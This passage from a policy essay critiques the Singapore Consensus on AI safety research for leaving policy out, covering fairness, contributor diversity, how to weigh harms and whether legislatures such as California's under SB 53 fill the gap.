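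Some researchers want to put social harms first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later supported the second Singapore exchange, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers rather than harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

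Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited machine learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) and found that very few considered possible negative consequences. Bengio and colleagues cite this work when they warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for making a model respect many viewpoints distract attention from bias and unequal power. However, they give this line of criticism only a few lines, in the section on specifying how systems should behave.

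The contributors also come from a narrow range of places. In 2026, 79 of the 115 people counted earlier worked for organisations based in the United States, Singapore or mainland China. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they drafted the text in English and that its contributors represent only some parts of the world. They note that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. AI can still harm those people, for example if they appear in a deepfake or depend on a hospital attacked with an AI agent.

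More research would not settle how to weigh one harm against another. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported having their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. They also write that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. If, to use invented numbers, such an attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would harm 120 million people, the expected number of victims would also be 1.2 million a year.

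A funder would still have to decide whether to put money towards certain harms before unlikely ones, how to compare a death with a deepfake, and how far to trust the 1 per cent figure. These are political questions, and choosing what to emphasise in a research list in effect answers them, whether or not anyone has discussed them.

A policy chapter might not have brought questions of fairness into the open, because the same people would have written it by the same process, without votes or published drafts. A more varied group of contributors would probably have helped more. Still, policy proposals make these questions harder to avoid, because a rule visibly helps some people and disadvantages others. In their call of September 2026, the leaders warned against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise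 and trusted evaluation. The Singapore research list includes little on who should get these things.

### Time spent on what is easy to agree on

Experts who disagree about regulation can easily agree that better tests would be useful, but this does not show that better tests are what the world most needs. In several places Bengio and colleagues identify lack of adoption as an obstacle. Watermarks and similar marks can help people recognise AI-generated content, yet the largest barrier to their success is "simply standardization and integration into applications". Developers have not set up all the secure facilities for outside auditors that they could. Few organisations that use AI undergo safety audits. The text still deals mostly with research, as its scope rule requires.

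The 2026 meeting took up little time that could have gone to policy. If all 115 people had attended both days, they would have spent 230 working days there, not counting the time spent writing. That is about one person's working year, which would not have been enough to do much for global governance.

Ministers have limited attention, and Singapore's leaders have used some of theirs to promote the Consensus abroad. This has not obviously led them to neglect governance, since Prime Minister Wong mentioned the Consensus while proposing his incident-reporting pilot. The Consensus might be more likely to displace policy work for an official in another country who has an hour a month for AI, but nobody has studied how such officials divide their time.

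Some of the experts also work on policy elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should put SB 53 into effect. One of its authors, Stephen Clare, contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, and Dawn Song, who sat on the steering committee for both Singapore exchanges, was one of Carnegie's advisers. Leaving policy out may be a greater loss for staff of Chinese companies, who have fewer opportunities to discuss rules with foreign colleagues.

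### Which costs come from the scope rule

Two hypothetical changes help to separate the effects of excluding policy from the effects of the text being voluntary and unfunded. In the first, the organisers add a policy chapter and change nothing else. In the second, the text still covers only technical research, but governments fund that research and require companies to use its results. The table gives a rough judgement of each change's likely effects.

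| Cost | Add a policy chapter | Add money and legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods go unused | Little change | Much smaller, because companies would have to use them |
| Nobody has to act | Somewhat smaller, because the text could name who should do what | Smaller for research and safeguards, but not for decisions such as whether to pause |
| The text serves as cover | Little change, because a company could cite a vague policy chapter too | Smaller, because outsiders could check what companies did |
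| Contested choices go undebated | Somewhat smaller | Little change, and the choices would matter more |
| Attention goes to easy subjects | Smaller, if the contributors stayed | Little change |

The most serious problem is that companies do not use methods they already have, mainly because they are not obliged to. The Singapore Consensus did not cause this by excluding policy, and a voluntary policy chapter would hardly reduce it. Funding would help with research that nobody has done yet, but it would not have made OpenAI monitor its tests, because the company already had the tools.

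The rule excluding policy is more clearly responsible for the narrow use of experts' attention and for some of the missing discussion of responsibility and fairness. These costs are smaller and harder to measure, and the organisers could reduce some of them without changing the rule, for example by inviting more people from poorer countries or publishing disagreements about priorities.

Giving the Singapore text legal force would itself be a policy. Governments could require monitoring or fund research even if the text didn't recommend it, so whether they do depends on people outside the exchange.

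### Whether other bodies fill the gap

The strongest general defence of the scope rule is that other bodies, including state legislatures and companies, already work on governance. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for developing the most advanced models, OpenAI published proposals on safety and security, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation.

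The Carnegie report is an example of the research that the scope rule leaves to others. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to ease a dilemma, since acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report examines which companies such a law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Regulators have to answer these questions, and a better test for dangerous abilities would not answer any of them.

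Dividing the work this way is sensible as long as nothing important is left out. The Hugging Face breach was left out, since it apparently fell outside both California's and the EU's reporting rules, and no American federal law covers such incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but even they write that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

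Each governance body with legal force covers one jurisdiction. The International Dialogues on AI Safety include scientists from the United States and China, but they have no legal force and few participants from companies. The American and Chinese governments' dialogue is new, and they have not published the details of its incident channel.

That others do the governance work is therefore a strong reason to leave out national laws, but a weaker reason to leave out questions that need researchers and company staff from both countries. The Singapore exchange already brings those people together. Its companion report compares official guidance on AI agents from four jurisdictions, and it could have done the same for rules on models that a company tests but never releases. Nobody would have had to endorse a rule, and the comparison might have exposed the gap in the rules that left the July breach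 uncovered.
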